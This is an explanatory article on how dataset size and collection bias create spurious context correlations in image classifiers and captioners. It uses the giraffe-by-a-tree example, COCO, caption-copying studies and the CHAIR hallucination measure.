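# Dataset size and spurious context correlations in learned classifiers

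## How the surroundings of an object become evidence for it

Image-recognition systems learn what objects look like from photographs, which seldom show an object by itself. Giraffes stand among acacias, microwave ovens sit in kitchens, and skis usually appear with a person on them. A program trained on such pictures may use the surroundings as part of its evidence for the object, so it recognises giraffes well beside trees but badly on open ground. Researchers call the link between surroundings and label a spurious correlation when it holds in the training pictures but need not hold where people use the program. A shortcut is a decision rule that exploits such a link and scores well on pictures like the training set. The standard example is an image captioner from about 2015 that produced a caption about a giraffe next to a tree, after training on many near-identical photographs of giraffes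 by trees.

Adding more photographs can stop a classifier from treating an object's surroundings as evidence for it, but whether it does depends on where the link between the two came from. Most of the reasoning needs only a table with four cells and some elementary probability.

### Classifiers, captioners and ordinary training

A classifier takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. An image captioner returns a sentence. Most captioners build the sentence one word at a time. At each step, the program computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far, and outputs a likely one. After "a giraffe standing next to a", the word "tree" is probable whatever the image shows. The probabilities that come from the preceding words alone are called the language prior. When a captioner names an object that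 is absent from the image, the error is called an object hallucination.

Both kinds of program are nowadays neural networks, which is to say long formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers from examples, each a photograph with its correct label or with a caption that a person wrote. A loss function assigns every example a penalty, small when the network gave the right answer a high probability and large when it did not. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, in the literature) adjusts the numbers so as to make the average penalty over all n training examples as small as possible:

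average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is an image, y its label, f the network and ℓ the penalty. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing in this objective refers to the background or to any other incidental attribute. The procedure only lowers the average penalty, and using a tree lowers it if the tree helps to predict the label and is easier to pick up than a coat pattern.

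The training distribution is the source of the training examples, a mixture of places, cameras, photographers' preferences and editors' choices that determines how often each kind of picture appears. An image is out-of-distribution if it comes from a source with different statistics. Developers usually test a network on photographs set aside from the same collection before training. This measures performance only on the training distribution, so a network that relies on trees passes the test as long as the reserved photographs contain the same trees.

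Context means everything in an image other than the object in question, such as other objects, the background, and the type of scene. Two things co-occur when they appear in the same image, and their co-occurrence rate is the share of images of one that also show the other. A core feature is evidence that belongs to the object itself, such as a giraffe's neck and coat.

### A table with four cells

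Suppose that someone collects 2,000 animal photographs, half of them of giraffes, and notes whether each contains a tree. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented numbers | Tree in the image | No tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Other animal | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Each cell is a group, meaning the images that share one combination of label and context. Trees co-occur with giraffes at a rate of 98%, and the 20 giraffes without a tree are out-of-context images. Now take the crudest possible shortcut: answer "giraffe" whenever there is a tree, and "other" whenever there is none. It is right on 980 + 700 of the 2,000 photographs, or 84%, without any information about giraffes at all. On treeless giraffes it is right 0% of the time, and likewise on other animals beside trees. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is therefore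 zero. The average conceals this because the two failing groups make up only 16% of the pictures. (Those 320 pictures do contradict the shortcut, and why training so often keeps it anyway is a separate matter, for a later section.)

Real collections can be more lopsided than this. COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a Microsoft dataset of over 120,000 photographs with 80 labelled object types, and COCO-Stuff adds labels for background materials such as grass and sky. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020), Singh, Mahajan and colleagues counted 2,209 COCO-Stuff images of skis with a person and 29 without, so 1.3% of the ski images showed skis out of context.

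*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a common formal definition, which divides an image into a core part and a spurious part. The core part has the same distribution, given the label, in training and in testing, as with the giraffe's neck, which looks the same everywhere. The spurious part's distribution, given the label, differs between the two settings, as with trees that accompany 98% of giraffes in the training collection and perhaps 30% of them somewhere else. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires the spurious part to add information about the label beyond what the core part supplies in training, and to add none in use. The broader definition suits photographs better, since a tree will often still be a hint of a giraffe in a new place, though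 a weaker one than in training.

Both definitions differ from the one used in statistics, where a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, either because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives the other two. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 papers on the subject and found very few that used causal definitions. Researchers mostly called a correlation spurious for practical reasons, such as that it fails on new data or that a person would not use it. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but each dependably predicts the other. An engineer may be quite happy to forecast tides from this correlation, even though a statistician would call it spurious. Similarly, giraffes on the savanna feed on trees, so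 the link between the two becomes a problem only when the pictures come from elsewhere.

A correlation in the data does not establish that a network trained on the data relies on it; finding that out takes an experiment on the network. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) makes this distinction for text. It measures correlations with the odds ratio, which for a four-cell table is the product of one diagonal divided by the product of the other. For the giraffe table, that is (980 × 700) / (20 × 300), or about 114. In a standard collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" goes with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava edited such cues out of the text and checked how the predictions changed. They found that BERT depended on cues for contradiction that RoBERTa, trained on the same sentences, did not use.

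### Links that arise by chance

Small datasets contain correlations that arise by chance. A network trained on 100 photographs, half of them of giraffes, can respond to thousands of image properties, such as a bright upper left corner, a fence, a tilted horizon or a bluish cast. Even if none of these is related to giraffes in general, some will correlate with the label in these 100 photographs.

How well the luckiest of them lines up follows a simple rule. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no link (between tree and giraffe in the invented table it is 0.71). For one irrelevant feature, its value in a sample of n pictures scatters around zero with a typical size of 1/√n. With d irrelevant features there are d such draws, and the largest of them lies roughly √(2 ln d) times further out than a typical one. Hence

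largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln d / n)

With d = 10,000 features, the rule gives 0.43 at n = 100 and 0.043 at n = 10,000. It is the leading term of a result for independent features in *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015), and including the next term lowers the two figures to about 0.40 and 0.040. Features of real images are not independent; if one corner is blue, for example, the corner beside it is usually blue too. This may matter less than it seems, because in the paper's simulations the distribution of the largest correlation did not change much when 500 of 1,000 features were strongly correlated with one another.

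The figure given by the rule depends much more on the number of photographs, n, than on the number of features, d. At n = 100, going from ten thousand features to a million raises the figure only from 0.43 to 0.53, because d enters through its logarithm. Multiplying the number of photographs by 100 divides the figure by ten.

Small samples are a bigger problem than the rule suggests because networks also combine features. In *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) simulated 60 observations of 6,400 unrelated variables, and repeated this 1,000 times. A suitable combination of four variables was practically indistinguishable from another variable that was unrelated to them. Similarly, a flexible enough model trained on 60 photographs could find a combination of weather features that accurately identifies which of them contain giraffes, even if giraffes and weather are unrelated.

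This is a chance correlation, a link that arises only because the sample is small. Adding more photographs from the same source removes it, even if they aren't carefully selected, because a coincidence in the first hundred pictures does not make the same coincidence more likely in the next hundred.

### Links that come from how people collect pictures

Collection bias is a link between an object and its surroundings that comes from how people take and select images. Photographers find giraffes where giraffes feed, like to include a tree in the frame, and upload the attractive pictures. Whoever assembles the dataset then searches for "giraffe" and keeps the clear results. Gathering more images in the same way does not remove the link between giraffes and trees.

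*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) works this out for language data with a model of a biased collector, and the model also applies to pictures. The collector draws examples from an unbiased source. Whenever an example has one particular combination of feature and label, the collector discards it with probability r and draws again. Suppose half of the treeless pictures in the source show giraffes and half show other animals, and the collector discards treeless giraffes with probability r. Other animals then make up 1/(2 − r) of the treeless pictures that remain. That share is 50% when r = 0 and 97% when r = 0.97, which is about the same as the 700 out of 720 in the invented table.

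The number of pictures affects the margin of error but does not appear in that expression. After 100 treeless pictures, the collector's estimate of the 97% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, and after 10,000, 0.17 points. With more pictures, the estimate converges on 97%, not 50%. Gardner and colleagues add that a bigger dataset makes even slight biases statistically unmistakable. If the share were 52% instead of 50%, the difference would be undetectable in 100 pictures, but in 10,000 it would be four standard errors, and a learner sensitive to small regularities could pick it up.

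These correlations can arise even when every photograph is accurate. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, builds collection bias into its test material by keeping or dropping examples according to their combination of label and some other feature. The remaining examples are unchanged, but the label and the feature now appear together at a different rate. Inspecting images one at a time therefore will not reveal the problem, because all 980 pictures of giraffes by trees are good pictures of giraffes.

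Bell and Wang retell a medical case with the same structure. A network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in a corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the token's position helped predict the disease. A hundred times as many scans from the same hospitals would have contained the same correlation.

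Shuffling the data is an easy way to rule out chance. Fan, Han and Liu compared the correlations in gene measurements from 148 prostate cancer samples with those that remained after they shuffled the rows at random, which removes every real link and leaves only chance correlations. The original data had more large correlations than the shuffled data, so chance could not account for all of them. The same test works for photographs if one shuffles the labels and recomputes the largest correlation. If the tree's 0.71 is well above anything in the shuffled sets, it is not a chance correlation. Shuffling cannot separate collection bias from a regularity of nature, because both are present in the source. Separating them requires pictures from a second source.

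### How many out-of-context images a collection contains

More photographs help even under collection bias, because the rare groups grow along with the common ones. If a share q of giraffe photographs lack a tree, n giraffe photographs include nq without a tree on average, and the probability that they include none is (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 2% of giraffe photographs show no trees (q = 2%), a set of 50 has one treeless photograph on average and a 36% chance of having none. A set of 500 has ten on average, and the chance of having none is 0.004%. If 1.3% of ski photographs show no person, the chance of having no such photograph is 52% in a set of 50 and about 0.15% in a set of 500.

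If every giraffe in the training set is beside a tree, "giraffe" and "giraffe beside a tree" fit the pictures equally well, and no amount of computation on those pictures can determine which is correct. Ye and colleagues call such data underspecified because several hypotheses describe them equally well. The learning procedure then settles on one of the simpler hypotheses. A few counterexamples are enough in principle to distinguish them, but how many a network needs before its behaviour changes is an empirical question that the counting rule does not answer.

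The rule assumes that the photographs are independent draws and that q is above zero. Thirty frames from a single safari stop are closer to one draw than to thirty, so a set of 500 pictures from fifteen stops may behave like a much smaller one. If the source never supplies a treeless giraffe, then q = 0 and (1 − q)ⁿ = 1 for every n, so no number of photographs from it will include one.

Each value of q also applies to only one kind of surrounding. Twenty photographs of giraffes without trees might all show grass. If giraffes indoors make up 0.1% of what the source yields, then 1,000 photographs still have a 37% chance of containing none, however well they cover the open plain. In their survey of big data, Fan and colleagues count it as the main advantage of very large samples that they contain usable numbers of rare subpopulations. But for a collection of any size, some surroundings are rare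 enough to be missing from it.

### Adding up the evidence in odds

A missing tree can count against a giraffe even when its neck is in plain view, and the effect is easy to calculate using odds. Odds of 10 to 1 mean a probability of 10/11, or 91%. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of how often it appears with a giraffe to how often it appears with another animal.

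In the invented table, a tree appears in 98% of giraffe images and 30% of others, so seeing a tree multiplies the odds of giraffe by 0.98/0.30, or about 3.3. A tree is missing from 2% of giraffe images and 70% of others, so not seeing one divides the odds by 0.70/0.02, or 35. A missing tree therefore changes the odds by a factor more than ten times as large as a visible tree does.

Start from even odds, as there are equally many giraffes and other animals, and consider two treeless photographs:

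- In a blurred one, neck and coat favour giraffe by 10 to 1. Dividing by 35 leaves odds of 0.29 to 1, a probability of 22%. The classifier answers "other".
- In a sharp one, neck and coat favour giraffe by 10,000 to 1. Dividing by 35 leaves 286 to 1, or 99.7%, and the tree has made no practical difference.

Body evidence of 35 to 1 exactly offsets the missing tree, and anything weaker is not enough. Singh and colleagues note that people, too, rely on context most when the object is ambiguous or partly hidden. This is sensible because the two kinds of evidence multiply, so a fixed factor for context can change the conclusion only when the evidence from the object is weak.

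The same arithmetic produces the opposite error, in which a model reports an object that is absent. Singh and colleagues illustrate both errors with kitchen appliances. A model may miss a microwave oven outdoors, and it may report a refrigerator in a kitchen that has only the microwave. In the giraffe table, if an image certainly shows a giraffe, the odds that it also shows a tree are 49 to 1 before counting any evidence from the pixels about the tree. If the pixels are ten times as likely without a tree as with one, the odds fall to 4.9 to 1, and a captioner that follows the training frequencies still mentions a tree with 83% confidence.

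Multiplying the factors is valid only if body evidence and tree evidence are independent given the label. Among giraffe pictures, for example, the ones with trees must show the body just as clearly as the ones without, and the same must hold for the other animals. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that under this condition the combined log-odds are the sum of the log-odds from each feature, minus the prior log-odds. Photographs are likely to violate the condition to some degree, partly because branches hide legs. Singh and colleagues also observed that skateboards with riders usually appear from similar viewpoints, while skateboards alone appear from many. An object out of its usual context may therefore look unfamiliar too. If so, the body evidence is weaker when the context is evidence against the correct label, and the sums above understate the damage.

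### When using the context is right

On pictures like the training set, it is correct to divide the odds of a giraffe by 35 when there is no tree. Suppose that all the photographs are poor and that the body evidence points to the right animal 90% of the time, for giraffes and others alike, so that going by the body alone gives 90% accuracy. The best rule for the invented table is to answer "giraffe" only if the body looks like a giraffe's and there is a tree. That rule is right on 88.2% of giraffes and 97% of other animals. The average is 92.6%, so an engineer who measured only accuracy on such pictures would be right to prefer this rule.

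In a park where trees appear in 30% of pictures, whatever the animal, the same rule identifies 27% of the giraffes. Its average accuracy is 62%, against 90% for the body alone, so a rule that gained 2.6 points on pictures like those in the training set loses 28 points in the park. With sharp photographs, in which the body evidence is right 99.9% of the time, the best rule for the training set follows the body in every case, and its accuracy doesn't fall in the park.

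*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* includes a synthetic version of this trade-off. One feature agreed with the label 75% of the time in every dataset. Another agreed with it 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in a second, and only 10% in the test set. Because the unstable feature was the better guide on average during training, an ordinarily trained classifier would be expected to follow it whenever the two disagreed, and so to score about 10% on the test set. The measured accuracy was 9.9%. A method that sought out the stable feature reached 74.9%. The best method reached 89.2% by keeping the unstable feature and using unlabelled test examples to relearn which label it indicated. The unstable feature was still highly informative in the test set, but ordinary training failed because the classifier kept the weight it had learned for that feature in training.

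## The giraffe caption and the photographs behind it, 2011–2016

In the early 2010s, computer-vision researchers generally thought that context helped recognition. A mobile phone in a street photograph, for example, may be a dark patch a few pixels wide, and the hand and ear beside it are the best evidence of what it is. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gave phones, sunglasses and chairs as examples of objects whose detection depends heavily on their surroundings, and built their dataset partly so that programs could learn to use such evidence. *COCO-Stuff* (2016) still listed help in recognising small or uncommon objects as an advantage of its background labels.

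This reasoning is sound as long as the surroundings stay the same across photograph collections. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, had already measured how much the collections of the time differed.

### Telling datasets apart

Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections to tell which collection an image came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier could do no better than guessing, which is right 8% of the time. The best version was right 39% of the time, and its accuracy kept rising as they added training images, with no sign of levelling off.

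Some of this is unsurprising, because some collections had more city scenes and others more countryside, and some held professional photographs while others held snapshots. Torralba and Efros therefore cropped the cars out of five collections and repeated the test on the crops. The classifier matched 61% of them to the right collection, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The most recognisable crops showed that Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side and that ImageNet had many racing cars.

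They also tested whether classifiers trained on one collection work on others, since a recognisable collection does no harm if they do. They trained a car classifier on each of six collections, using 500 images with a car and 2,000 without, and tested each classifier on all six. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a classifier ranks images with a car above those without. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own collection and 27.5 on the other five. Differences in difficulty between the test sets cannot explain this drop, because both averages give the six sets equal weight. Such differences can explain odd results for single collections. For example, a classifier for people trained on PASCAL VOC scored 20.7 on its own collection and 27.1 on the others, some of which had much easier pictures.

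Torralba and Efros suspected several causes. Keyword searches return only certain kinds of image, and photographers tend to take pictures of a given object in similar ways. In an image search for "mug", almost all the mugs had the handle on the right. The suspected cause closest to the giraffe problem is the choice of pictures without the object. Nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water, so they argued that a classifier needs many training pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats to learn to respond to the boat and not the water.

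In the four-cell table, those correspond to other animals beside trees. They would stop a classifier from answering "boat" for any stretch of water. But they include no boats out of water, so a classifier trained on them might still require both a boat and water before answering "boat". Torralba and Efros left the boat question for later work, but they ran a related test on car detectors. They kept each collection's own cars and drew the other test images from all six collections. For three of the six, the detection score fell by 16% to 20%, which suggests that the detectors mistook some unfamiliar objects for cars.

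They also compared how much training images from different collections helped. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images. In nearly every pair of collections they tried, images from the other collection helped less than images from the one being tested, even though most of the collections came from the internet. On PASCAL's test, a car from a collection called LabelMe was worth 0.26 of a car from PASCAL. A modest improvement to a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL cars would take about ten times as many PASCAL cars, or about 50,000 from LabelMe. These figures are for the methods of 2011, which used hand-designed image features, and there is no reason to expect the same figures for neural networks.

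### How Microsoft collected COCO

Lin and colleagues set out to avoid one of these biases in COCO. They observed that a search for "dog" mostly returns images of a large dog in the centre of the frame, which they call iconic images. Searches for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car", returned busier scenes that often contained several other kinds of object. They ran such searches on Flickr, a site where amateurs share photographs, and added searches that combined an object with one of 40 types of scene. When a pair was too rare to yield enough images, they searched for the object alone and paid online workers to remove the iconic results.

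The method worked as intended. An average COCO image contained 3.5 of the object types that the team labelled, and only 10% of images contained just one, compared with over 60% in ImageNet. The searches also helped determine which objects appear together in COCO. If a team searches Flickr for dogs with cars, its dataset will probably contain a higher share of such pictures than Flickr does.

To limit repetition, Lin and colleagues downloaded at most five pictures that one photographer had taken within a short time. They also removed near-duplicates between the training and test portions, and grouped images by photographer and date when they divided the collection. These steps deal with copies and bursts of frames from one camera, but not with dozens of photographers independently taking much the same picture of a giraffe.

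The team also applied the cross-collection test of Torralba and Efros. A detector trained on PASCAL averaged 29.6 on PASCAL and 16.9 on COCO, a difference of 12.7 points. The same program trained on COCO averaged 19.1 on COCO and 26.8 on PASCAL, so it scored 7.7 points higher on the collection it had not been trained on. Lin and colleagues concluded that COCO was the harder collection and that training on it carried over better to easier ones. On each collection, though, the detector trained on it scored two to three points higher than the other detector.

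The first release, in 2014, had 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images, each with five human-written captions. Its 80 labels cover objects with a definite shape. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) points out that they leave out grass and sky. They also leave out trees, so only the captions in the original dataset recorded whether a giraffe stood by a tree, and only if the caption writer thought the tree worth mentioning.

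### Two ways to write a caption

Two designs for captioning programs dominated the work on COCO in 2014 and 2015. Fang, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, divided the job into three stages:

1. A neural network looks at the image and estimates, for each of about a thousand common caption words, how likely the word is to appear in a caption. Training tells it which words people used for an image, but not which part of the image each word refers to. The words include verbs and adjectives, so it may return "giraffe", "grass", "tree" and "standing".
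2. A language model, trained on over 400,000 human captions, arranges the words into sentences. It keeps a list of the detected words it has yet to use and crosses each one off as it goes, and a finished sentence must contain a minimum number of them.
3. The program takes the 500 best sentences and ranks them again. One of the scores in this ranking comes from a further network, which converts the image and the sentence into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are.

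The other design, which Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), in *Show and Tell*, describe in detail, has no separate list of words. An image network, already trained to classify photographs, turns the picture into a fixed-length list of numbers. This goes into a recurrent network, which is a network with a memory that it updates at every step. The recurrent network receives the image once, at the start, and then builds the caption word by word. For an image I and a caption of words w₁ to w_N, the word probabilities combine as

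log p(caption | I) = log p(w₁ | I) + log p(w₂ | I, w₁) + … + log p(w_N | I, w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

Training adjusts the network to maximize this sum for the captions people wrote. To caption a new image, the program repeatedly extends its partial sentences by one word and keeps the k most probable results. This method is called beam search, and k is the beam size.

In both designs, the word "tree" could enter a caption without justification, but at different points. In the first, the detector might report a tree on weak evidence, or the language model might give a higher probability to a sentence that mentions one. In the second, the image and the preceding words contribute to a single probability, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the word.

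Both designs worked well by the usual measures. Google's team (Vinyals and colleagues) and Microsoft's team (Fang and colleagues) shared first place in a 2015 captioning competition on COCO.

### What the giraffe example showed

The published source of the giraffe example is *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016). The example is one of the successes of the captioner by Fang and colleagues, which described a COCO photograph as showing a giraffe standing on grass next to a tree. Zitnick had worked on both COCO and the captioner.

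The program could have produced the correct caption in two ways. It may have found a giraffe, some grass and a tree and worked out how they were arranged, or it may have recognised a familiar kind of picture and repeated what people usually write about it. The second was possible because the training photographs that Zitnick and colleagues printed next to the example were so similar in content that the same caption could have described all of them. Nothing in the test photograph would have made the two methods produce different captions, so the correct caption did not show which one the program had used.

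Zitnick and colleagues did not claim that captioners of that period put a tree beside every giraffe, though this stronger version of the story is popular. Supporting it would require photographs of giraffes without trees, with captions that mention a tree anyway, and their article has none. No earlier published source for the stronger version has turned up either. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) contains an isolated case, in which a much later model produced "a giraffe standing in a tall tree" for an image whose human caption mentions only dry shrubs. Captioners do name absent objects, but the systematic evidence for that dates from 2018 onwards.

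It is also unclear how often giraffes appear with trees in COCO. No published figure was found for the share of its giraffe photographs or captions that include a tree, and the 98% in the invented table is only an illustration. *What is Learned in Visually Grounded Neural Syntax Acquisition* (2020) prints five giraffe captions, apparently from COCO. One describes a giraffe under a tree beside a marina, and the others describe giraffes on a grassy field, on dirt, in a herd on a field, and resting a neck on rocks. Even if the five were a random sample, one in five would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Captions can also omit trees that are clearly visible in the photograph. COCO-Stuff's background labels would allow a proper count.

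The example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its popular version does. It shows that many COCO photographs are so similar that a good caption requires little analysis of the individual image. A correct caption for a typical photograph does not show whether the program used the tree as evidence for the giraffe or the giraffe as evidence for a tree.

### Borrowing captions from similar photographs

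Zitnick and colleagues had better evidence than a single giraffe caption. Two papers from Microsoft had tested how well a program could do by reusing existing captions instead of writing its own. *Language Models for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) compared this approach with both kinds of captioner, and *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) studied it in more detail.

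The borrowing program runs every image through a neural network and records the 4,096 numbers in its last hidden layer. Images with similar numbers usually have similar content. For a new image, the program finds the 90 most similar training images and collects the five captions of each, for a total of 450 candidates. It scores each candidate by how many words and short phrases it shares, on average, with the 125 other candidates it most resembles. Averaging over only these 125 keeps a few unusual captions from affecting the result. The program returns the highest-scoring candidate, called the consensus caption, unchanged.

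A program that took a random caption from the single most similar image scored 11.2 on BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and phrases (up to four words long) a caption shares with the captions people wrote for the same image. With 90 neighbours and the consensus rule, the score was 26.0. One picture's caption is likely to mention something peculiar to that picture, such as the colour of a car, whereas a caption that agrees with the descriptions of 90 pictures is usually safe. The consensus tends to be vague when the neighbours vary a lot and can be specific when they are very alike. If a photograph's neighbours mostly showed giraffes on grass by trees, the consensus caption would probably mention a giraffe, grass and a tree, and it would be wrong whenever the new photograph lacked the tree.

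The next table gives results for Fang and colleagues' captioner, a recurrent network that the Microsoft team built much like Vinyals and colleagues' network, and the borrowing program. Familiarity is a test image's average similarity to its 50 closest training images.

| Result on COCO | Detected words and language model | Recurrent network | Borrowed caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, all test images | 25.7 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
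| BLEU, least familiar fifth | 20.9 | 18.8 | 18.4 |
| BLEU, most familiar fifth | 29.9 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
| Captions identical to one in the training set | 30.0% | 60.3% | 100% |
| Captions judged as good as or better than a person's | 34.0% | 29.0% | 27.6% |

A program that could only copy captions scored slightly higher on BLEU than the two that composed sentences. Although nobody had programmed the recurrent network to copy, 60.3% of its captions matched a training caption word for word, compared with 4.8% of the captions that people wrote for the same images. It produced only about 6,700 different captions for 20,244 images, or about one for every three images.

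Vinyals and colleagues found the same tendency in their own system. With a beam size of 20, its best caption was already in the training set 80% of the time. When they reduced the beam size to 3, the share fell to 60% and the captions improved, which they took as a sign that the network had fitted the training set too closely. A wider search should find captions to which the network assigns a higher probability, and those were more often in the training set.

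A copied caption can still be correct. "A man riding a wave on a surfboard" is a good description of hundreds of photographs, and people might well accept it for all of them. All three programs did worse on unfamiliar images, but that alone proves little. Unusual pictures may be harder for any program, and people may describe them in more varied words, which lowers BLEU even for a good caption. These effects apply to all three programs, but their scores fell by different amounts. From the most to the least familiar fifth of the images, BLEU fell by 9 points for the captioner of Fang and colleagues, 13.2 for the recurrent network and 14.8 for the borrowing program. In the companion paper, Devlin and colleagues divided the images into ten bands of familiarity and again found that the borrowing program came out ahead on familiar images and behind on unfamiliar ones.

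The recurrent network behaved much more like the borrowing program than like the third system. The giraffe example came from that third system, which copied the least and held up best on unfamiliar images.

The experiment shows that the recurrent network depended on having seen similar pictures, but it does not isolate the effect of the surroundings. The measure of familiarity uses the whole image, so a photograph may count as unfamiliar because of a strange background, an odd pose or a rare combination of ordinary objects. Isolating that effect would require showing the same object in different settings.

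### What the human judges preferred

The near-tie between copying and composing is partly a result of how BLEU scores captions. BLEU gives higher scores to typical descriptions, which is what a consensus caption provides, whereas a person may choose an unusual phrase or an unexpected detail. On COCO's official test set, human-written captions scored only 21.7, against 29.1 for the captioner of Fang and colleagues.

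Human judges did see a difference when they compared each program's captions with a person's caption for the same image, for 1,000 images with five judgements on each. They rated 34.0% of the captions from Fang and colleagues' system, and 27.6% of the borrowed captions, as good as the person's or better. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on each figure is about 1.5 percentage points, so the 6.4-point gap is probably real. The recurrent network's 29.0% is too close to the borrowed captions' figure to say which was better. Combining the network with Fang and colleagues' system raised BLEU to 27.3 but barely changed the judges' rating, at 34.2%.

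In the 2016 article, Zitnick and colleagues report lower figures of 21.6% for borrowed captions and up to 27.3% for more advanced systems. They do not explain where the 21.6% comes from, but the 27.3% matches the official results of the 2015 competition, as Vinyals and colleagues report them. Judges in that competition rated 27.3% of the Google team's captions as good as or better than a person's. They gave the same rating to 26.8% of the captions from Fang and colleagues, whose system had received 34.0% in the earlier study. In both sets of figures, borrowed captions score about six points below the better captioner's.

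When judges in the competition compared one person's caption with another's, they rated it as good or better only 63.8% of the time. By this measure, copying did about a third to a half as well as a person would, which is very good for a program that cannot describe a scene nobody has described before. *Technical Report: Image Captioning with Semantically Similar Images* (Kolář, Hradiš and Zemčík, 2015) describes another entry that borrowed captions. That entry received low marks for average correctness but was competitive in the share of captions as good as a person's, as one would expect if borrowed captions either fit well or are badly wrong.

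Zitnick and colleagues concluded that captioning was too easy to test understanding, and proposed that programs should answer questions about images instead. They collected over 760,000 questions and tested how well people could answer without seeing the image. People who saw only the question answered correctly 33% of the time, compared with 57% for those who also had a caption and 78% for those who saw the image. A caption therefore leaves out much of what the questions ask for. But the new test also had patterns that a program could learn from the answers, just as a captioning program can learn that captions mentioning giraffes often mention trees. People who answered without seeing the image tended to say "red" for questions about colour and "yes" for yes-or-no questions.

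### Photographers with the same habits

Part of the fault may lie with COCO, rather than the programs, for containing too many similar pictures. Devlin and colleagues attributed some of this lack of variety to the way the COCO team chose images, each of which had to show one of 80 types of object. If that were the whole explanation, a dataset collected on other principles would not have the problem.

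Zitnick and colleagues doubted this, arguing that even a random sample of web images shows a photographer bias, because people like similar things and take similar pictures of them. They gave no measurement to support the claim, though the mugs with their handles on the right are a small example. The game of guessing the dataset cannot settle the matter, because it detects only differences between collections. If every collection had the same preference for giraffes by trees, neither the game nor the cross-collection tests would reveal it. Torralba and Efros noted that photographers' habits might be much the same in all their datasets.

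If Zitnick and colleagues are right, no single collector caused this collection bias, and downloading more pictures from the same kinds of website will not remove it. The extra pictures would, however, provide closer neighbours for typical photographs, making copying more accurate on those photographs and harder to notice in an ordinary test.

Vinyals and colleagues were more optimistic, expecting systems like theirs to improve as datasets grew. Their own results show both why they thought so and where the improvement might stop. Flickr8k and Flickr30k are captioned collections from the same research group, with 6,000 and 28,000 training images. Training on Flickr30k instead of Flickr8k raised the score on the Flickr8k test set by 4 BLEU points. COCO is larger still, but a different team had collected it in a different way, and training on it lowered the scores by 10 points. Some of that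 loss came from differences in vocabulary between the two sets of captions, so it overstates the effect of the pictures. On PASCAL, a collection that matched neither Flickr30k nor COCO, training on COCO gave a score of 59, compared with 53 for Flickr30k.

The effect of photographers' shared habits depends on where the pictures to be captioned come from. Vinyals and colleagues hoped that captioners would help visually impaired people to follow images on the web. Most of those images come from photographers who probably framed the giraffe in the usual way, so the training photographs are a reasonable guide to them, but less so to pictures from a camera fixed to a fence post, which no photographer frames. To test captioners on less typical images, Devlin and colleagues suggested collecting a new test set with different search queries from those used for COCO. This would reveal any dependence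 on COCO's own searches, but if the new pictures also came from Flickr, the same kind of people would have taken them.

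## Captioners that name absent objects, 2017–2023

The caption in the 2016 giraffe example was correct, so it showed little about what the program relied on. Wrong captions are more informative. If a captioner mentions a bench that isn't in the photograph, something else must have led to the word. From 2017 on, several groups counted such errors and tried to find their causes.

### Two ways for an absent object to get in

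Image features, the numbers that an image network computes from the pixels, can lead a captioner to name an absent object. If nearly all the surfboards in the training photographs are on or near a beach, training may produce features that respond to sand and waves, and the captioner may use these as evidence of a surfboard and mention one in a caption for an empty beach.

The other reason captioners name absent objects is the language prior, which makes "table" a likely word after "a group of people sitting around a", whatever the image shows.

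A single caption rarely shows whether the image or the preceding words led a captioner to name an absent object. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021) includes a photograph of a man on a beach. One captioner's description mentioned a surfboard and another's mentioned a frisbee, but he had neither. The sand may have led to these words, or the phrase "a man on a beach with a" may have. The remedy depends on the cause, because a better image network will not help much if the captioner gives too much weight to the preceding words.

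### How CHAIR counts hallucinated objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure of how often captioners name absent objects. They named it CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, and it has two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

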